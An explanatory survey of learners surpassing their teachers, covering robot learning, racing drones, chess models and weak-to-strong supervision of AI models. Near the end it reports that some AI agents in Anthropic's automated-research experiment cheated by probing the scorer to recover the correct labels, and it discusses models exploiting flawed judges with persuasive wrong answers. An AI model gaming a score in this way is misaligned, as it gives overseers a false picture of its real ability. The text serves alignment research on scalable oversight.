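Luo and colleagues called the robot's speed "super-human", but their results table compares it with controllers trained by imitation. For the tasks in the table above, those controllers learned from the same amount of human demonstration and correction as the robot. When planning how much data to collect, the researchers assumed that a human run takes about 10 seconds, nearly twice the robot's average of 5.4 seconds. The robot was plausibly faster than its operators, but the researchers reported no direct comparison. The success rates don't show that it was more reliable than its operators either, because an imitator that fails half the time is probably much less reliable than the person it imitates.

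The robot still depended on people to learn. Without demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded on any of the three tasks the researchers tried. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped an object in a pan every time, but it inserted the memory card only 48 percent of the time and never assembled the dashboard. Human help seems to have guided the robot toward a solution, which it then refined through practice.

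*ReF-HIL* (2026) describes a newer system that also starts from 20 successful demonstrations per task and learns from practice and corrections. The paper tests the system on five real tasks, including long ones with flexible objects, and compares it with HIL-SERL and two other learning methods. The results therefore show progress in robot learning, but not whether the robot surpassed its operators.

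### Learning from good and bad attempts

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a much larger model through practice. π\*0.6, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a *vision-language-action model*, which converts camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Before this practice, it had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robots.

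During practice, people mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes steps in to correct a mistake. A second network then learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The researchers use its predictions to calculate an *advantage*, which measures whether the robot has made more progress than expected:

$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward, normally −1 for each step, and $V(o_t)$ is the predicted total of future rewards given what the robot observes at step $t$. The researchers look 50 steps ahead. Suppose the network predicts that 500 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 420. The advantage is $-50-420+500=30$, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of schedule. If the later prediction is 480, the advantage is −30.

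Amin and colleagues label each action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. They usually set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the new experience counts as positive. They train the model on all the data with these labels, then instruct it to act in the "positive" way when it is used. Labeling individual actions makes fuller use of mixed data than ranking whole attempts, because a slow attempt can still contain one quick, clean fold.

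The team measured *throughput*, the number of successes per hour, which depends on both speed and reliability.

| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without corrections | About 1.5 times |
| Folding varied laundry | 500 s | 450 attempts and 287 with corrections | More than 2 times |
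| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts and 429 with corrections | More than 2 times |
| Assembling boxes | 600 s | 600 attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | About 2 times |

These gains are measured against the same model before it practised, so the comparison is again with a learned controller. On the laundry and espresso tasks where throughput more than doubled, the failure rate fell by about half. The final model succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on every task except varied laundry, where the test item was a button-up shirt. In a separate demonstration, it made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

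Practice can also correct a specific error. The model often folded an orange T-shirt with the collar facing down, but after two rounds of 600 attempts it folded the shirt correctly 97 percent of the time. Nobody demonstrated the correct fold again during those rounds, though people did have to specify that the collar should face up.

### When can the teacher no longer help?

Corrections give a rough comparison between the robot and its teacher, because an operator has a reason to step in only when they expect to do better than the robot. With HIL-SERL, operators stepped in less and less, and in the training runs that Luo and colleagues plotted, they eventually stopped. This suggests that the robot no longer made mistakes its operators could see how to fix, but it does not show that the operators would have been slower.

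Amin and colleagues ran into this limit with T-shirts. As the robot's speed approached that of the expert who had collected the demonstrations, useful corrections became hard to provide. They describe the robot's speed as closely resembling the expert's, which is not evidence that the robot was faster. They add that taking over is disruptive, and that even experts can't use corrections to improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. Corrections mainly fix large mistakes, and the robot has to find the smaller improvements by itself.

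Robots are still clearly worse than their teachers at some tasks that involve cloth or precise work with two hands. In the DemoSpeedup experiments, the best controller cloned from demonstrations put away chopsticks, a bowl and a plate in only 19 of 33 attempts, and the best result for pulling a battery wire off a toy bomb was 11 successes in 27 attempts. Human operators had done both tasks well enough to record 100 demonstrations of each.

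Remote control also limited those operators. Guo and colleagues observed that even people with more than 100 hours of experience could not control the robot as fluently as their own hands, because they couldn't feel what the robot touched and often couldn't see it properly. Given the slowdowns in the RoboPaint comparison, a robot that is two or three times as fast as a remote-control demonstration may be no faster than a person doing the task directly.

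### Drones that practised in simulation

Drone racing avoids the problem of awkward controls because the human opponents are champions who have trained on their equipment for years. The pilots steer their drones through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera.

In 2022, a drone called Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in races, a result its developers published in 2023. It won several heats and set the fastest time. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes a related experiment from June 2022. A controller trained by reinforcement learning beat three champions in time trials after the pilots had practised on the track for a week. Cameras around the arena gave the controller almost perfect information about the drone's position, and it reacted with less delay than the pilots. As with the Stanford helicopters,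 better information may explain part of its lead.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that flew without arena cameras, using a single forward-facing camera and motion sensors. The organisers of a competition in Abu Dhabi supplied the drone and the track. A small neural network controlled the motors directly, 500 times a second. The researchers trained it in a simulator, rewarding it for passing through gates and penalising it for crashes. To prepare it for the real drone, they varied most of the simulated drone's physical properties by 40 percent or more.

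In April 2025 the drone won a knockout tournament against three former world champions. Its best time there was 16.59 seconds for two laps, and the best human time was 19.14. None of the three opponents has a finishing time for the race against the drone, and the drone has none for the final, so not every win came from a full race between two finishers. The difference in best times is still large enough to show that the drone could fly the track faster.

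The drone's advantage was in speed more than reliability. Bahnam and colleagues trained several controllers, and the most reliable one completed 88 percent of its 43 flights, but its fastest time, about 23 seconds, was slower than the best pilot's. At least two other teams' drones lost to human pilots in the first round.

*An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported this victory in October 2026, but a person had already won the next championship. In January 2026 the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute in a best-of-nine final, as Dajani (2026) reported in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Each had won four races before the last, in which the drone clipped a gate and could not recover, according to DroneDJ. The institute's team had also flown the fastest autonomous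 lap of the event, 12.03 seconds, as Bernama reported in *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*. With a result this close, the pilot and the drone may have been about equally good. Two equal opponents would be tied after eight races 27 percent of the time.

The drones' success shows what a controller can learn when the goal is easy to measure and simulated crashes do no damage. A simulator can time a lap and check whether the drone passed through every gate, so the controller doesn't have to infer what a pilot was trying to do. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, the controller flew a visibly different path from the champions. Folding a shirt is harder to practise this way because cloth is difficult to simulate and people have to decide what counts as a good fold.

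However, a clear goal is not always enough for a robot to outperform humans. Lap times are just as easy to measure in car racing, but autonomous racing cars were still a few seconds slower than human drivers in September 2026, according to *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* (Maher, 2026).

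## Can AI models learn past the errors of their human supervisors?

Chatbots also learn from people. Their developers first train them to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, which is called *pre-training*. The developers then train the chatbots further on *labels*, such as whether a statement is true, and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The text, labels and judgements all contain mistakes, so the developers face much the same problem as the helicopter researchers, but they usually can't measure the error in an answer as directly as a helicopter's distance from its intended path.

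### A chess model that beat the players it copied

Chess is a convenient test because ratings measure how well someone plays. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character of a record, with no access to the rules or a board. Each model's training games came only from players rated up to a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500.

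A trained model gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called the *temperature* determines how it chooses among them. At temperature 1, it plays each move about as often as the players would. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move.

Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Both were therefore rated above every player in their training data, which is a stricter result than beating the average demonstrator. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

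At temperature 1, a perfect copy in effect picks a player at random and makes that player's move. Its expected score in any position is the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's. At a low temperature, the model almost always makes the most common move, as if the players had voted. Suppose 40 percent of players find the good move and the other 60 percent divide equally among six blunders. The model blunders 60 percent of the time at temperature 1 and almost never near 0. The parking clone that always issues the driver's most common command works the same way. Both methods fail when the most common choice is wrong, so a blunder that most players make becomes almost certain at a low temperature.

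In the chess experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding a few serious mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. The stronger players' moves also varied less in the positions the researchers could compare. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible because voting can remove players' random mistakes, not supply ideas that most of them lack. The researchers caution that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions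 beyond those of human experts.

### Many writers with different mistakes

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with invented facts, which no model could have learned in pre-training. They simulated 100 experts, each right about only 20 percent of the facts and wrong about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the rest gave many different wrong ones.

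The researchers made the experts' errors independent, but real non-experts tend to share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out. A model can still learn the right answer if people write more about subjects they understand. Suppose nine people share a misconception about a law and one lawyer knows better. If each of them writes about it once, the misconception outnumbers the right answer nine to one, but if the lawyer writes about it 20 times, the right answer is more common, by 20 to nine. In the experiments, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy this way with enough experts, even when each knew only 1 percent of the facts.

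Questions that no single expert could answer were harder. The model had to combine a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another. It got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing strategy, and more than 60 percent right when it wrote out the intermediate step.

A chatbot has an advantage here over the Stanford helicopter, which had no other pilots' flights to outvote one pilot's habits.

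### Supervising a more capable model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when the learner is more capable than its supervisor. The authors, then at OpenAI, expected that people would one day have to supervise such models. They tested a stand-in for that situation, with a small language model in the role of the human:

1. Train the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
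2. Train a large, pre-trained model (the student) on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do. This is the ceiling.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

In an image-recognition experiment, the supervisor was right 56.6 percent of the time, the student 64.2 percent and the ceiling model 74.9 percent. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 41.5 percent of the gap. A student that recovers a larger share of the gap is not necessarily a better model. Another student recovered 57.8 percent but was right only 60.7 percent of the time, because its ceiling was 63.7 percent.

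In the main experiments, the students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | Effect of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, smallest supervisor and largest student | About 25% | Raised it to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Improved it, especially for large students |
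| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Added about 10 to 20 percentage points |

The poor result in the last row matters because developers use such predictions as a reward function when training chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human judgements would probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

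The remedy for chess was to train a series of models, each somewhat larger than the last, with each one supervising the next. For predicting preferences, it was to let the student first read the chatbot conversations without any labels. The most successful remedy, for the language tasks, let the student partly overrule its supervisor. In place of the supervisor's label, the student learned from the target

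$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w+\alpha\,\hat f$$

where $f_w$ is the supervisor's probability that a statement is true, $\hat f$ is the student's own current verdict (1 for true, 0 for false), and $\alpha$ is the weight on that verdict. The weight rose to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives a statement a probability of 0.4 and the student's verdict is "true", the target is $0.25\times0.4+0.75=0.85$.

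This works only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor, since the formula also reinforces the student's mistakes. As with the helicopter advice, the researchers supplied some knowledge of their own. They balanced the data so that about half of the statements were true, and they set the threshold so that the student labeled about half of them true.

### Which mistakes the student learns

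The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes matters as much as the number. When Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they built a supervisor whose predictions the student could easily reproduce, the student barely improved on it, even though the labels were just as accurate. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's label to the text of every question. Ordinary training then recovered 0.2 percent of the gap instead of about 20 percent, and the remedy that had recovered about 80 percent recovered only about 5 percent.

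These easily reproduced mistakes correspond to the shared errors in the pilot's flights, and more labels from the same supervisor don't remove them. More training can even make a student worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Two theoretical papers from 2025, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun) and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also warn against training for too long.

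Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a mathematical reason why the improvement stops. They analyse a greatly simplified student. Let $r$ be the distance between its current settings and the correct ones. Once the student is close enough to the correct settings, each training step pulls it towards them with a strength of at least

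$$\mu r^2-\varphi r=r\,(\mu r-\varphi)$$

where $\mu$ describes how strongly correct labels would pull and $\varphi$ is a limit on the supervisor's bias. This is positive only while $r$ is greater than $\varphi/\mu$. If $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\varphi$ is 0.1, the student can count on improving until it is 0.2 away from the correct settings, but no further.

According to the analysis, a student without pre-training starts from random settings, which are too far away for the pull to work, even with correct labels. Yao and colleagues examined hundreds of copies of language models saved at different points in pre-training, and found that students began to outperform their supervisors only after enough pre-training. Like the physics in the helicopter's algorithm, pre-training therefore gives the learner information about the right answer that does not come from the supervisor.

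*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly concludes that, in its framework, biased labels do not lead the student to the right answer even with unlimited data. For example, if nearly all the cows in a supervisor's training photographs stand on grass, the supervisor may be biased towards labeling other animals on grass as cows. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) works out when a student can overcome such misleading associations and proposes a remedy for when it can't.

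A strong model trained by a weaker supervisor can also be confidently wrong on the questions where that supervisor is unreliable. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) compares four ways of training a strong model on weak supervision and suggests that the variance of the model's confidence scores could give early warning of this problem. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries to prevent the damage by predicting which questions the strong model can already answer, so that training can leave out harmful labels. This worked better than always using the supervisor's labels.

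### Open models and automated researchers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same basic result outside OpenAI in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 12 pairs of openly available models and 15 language tasks. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2 percent of the time, the students 82.5 percent and the ceiling models 86.3 percent, so the students closed a little under half of the gap between the supervisors and the ceiling models.

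The students gained more when they and their supervisors made different mistakes, partly because a weak supervisor can sometimes provide information that the student lacks. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42 percent of the time. But Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If developers increasingly use AI models to supervise other AI models, students may have fewer differences to learn from.

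By 2026, AI agents had found much better training methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which the students of 2023 had done worst. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 percent. Their best method, without further changes, recovered 94 percent of the gap in checking mathematics and 47 percent in checking code.

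The full report of the experiment, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, includes a method that weighs evidence much as the helicopter's Kalman smoother did. It estimates how reliable each of the supervisor's labels is, then combines the label with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives answer A a 70 percent chance of being better than answer B, but the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right about 60 percent of such pairs, the probability that A is better is

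$$\frac{0.7\times0.4}{0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6}\approx0.61$$

so the student keeps its opinion. If the supervisor is right about 80 percent of them, the probability falls to 0.37 and the student should change its mind.

This method recovered 78 percent of the gap between the small models in the experiment. On the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect they did not draw out the large model's own judgments well enough.

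The agents also had help that the supervisor of a superhuman model would lack. They could make as many attempts as they liked, and after each one they received a score that the researchers calculated from correct labels. Some agents cheated by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose, which let them work out the correct labels. The researchers disqualified those entries. The remaining results show that a student can learn past nearly all of its supervisor's errors on some tasks, but people still need a way to find the right training method for tasks where they don't have the correct answers.

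### Is judging easier than doing?

A supervisor may not need to know the answer in advance, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, while checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. In research, Wen and colleagues took far less time to understand and check the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. The helicopter pilot could recognise flying that he considered better than his own demonstrations.

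On this view, the judge can be flawed too, as long as it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Suppose a model answers 30 percent of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones. Of 100 answers, the judge accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so 66 percent of the accepted answers are right. If developers train the model to reproduce the accepted answers, it will be right 66 percent of the time. If the judge stays as accurate as before, a second round raises this to 90 percent and a third to 98.

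However, the result depends on which wrong answers the judge accepts. Suppose one in five of the model's wrong answers is persuasive enough that the judge always accepts it, and the judge rejects the rest. The judge's record at the start is the same as before, and the first round again raises the model to 66 percent. After that round, the only wrong answers left are the persuasive ones. The judge accepts all of these but only 90 percent of the right answers, so each further round trains the model to give more wrong answers that look right. The model is right 63 percent of the time after two rounds and 43 percent after ten, although the judge approves of more and more of its answers.

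AI judges do have biases that could cause this. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge whether other models' answers were right, without showing them the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent.

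Judging can also be hard. Burns and colleagues describe a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A person could run the program and see that it appears to work, but might be unable to tell whether it is safe. The argument that judging is easier than doing is therefore weaker when the supervisor has to rely on an impression instead of a reliable check.

### Where the comparison with the helicopter breaks down

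The helicopter researchers could state part of the goal independently of the pilot's flights, for example that a flip should stay in one place. Training methods for AI models sometimes use a similar rule. If a model prefers answer A to answer B, it should still do so when the two appear in the opposite order:

$$p(A>B)=1-p(B>A)$$

One of the automated researchers' methods relied heavily on this rule and recovered 93 percent of the gap. But unlike the advice about the flip, which described good flying, the rule requires only consistency, so a model that always prefers the longer answer follows it perfectly.

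Cameras and sensors also measured what the helicopter did, so the researchers could correct their model of its dynamics without relying on the pilot's beliefs. Some AI tasks also allow results to be checked directly. One of Anthropic's agents ran the code it was supposed to assess to see whether it was correct. That was cheating in an experiment about weak supervision, but it would be sensible in ordinary use. No such test exists for whether advice is wise or a research plan is sound. When a model departs from its supervisor's judgement on such a question, it can also be unclear whether the model has corrected a mistake or ignored a preference.

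Unlike the helicopter and surgical-robot controllers, chatbots learn from a vast amount of human writing and may become very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. A model that can predict its supervisor's mistakes can earn a perfect score by repeating them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 experiments may therefore have given overly optimistic results. Their student models were poor at imitating the small models' mistakes, and the larger students imitated them even less. The students had also probably seen similar questions with good human answers during pre-training, so knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out.

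The image experiment is some evidence against this last worry, because the students had seen no labels in pre-training and still outperformed their supervisor. But the supervisor was another neural network, so its mistakes may have differed from a person's. To test the comparison more directly, Burns and colleagues suggested having third-graders supervise the strongest models. The children's mistakes would be human ones, and adults could still check the answers.
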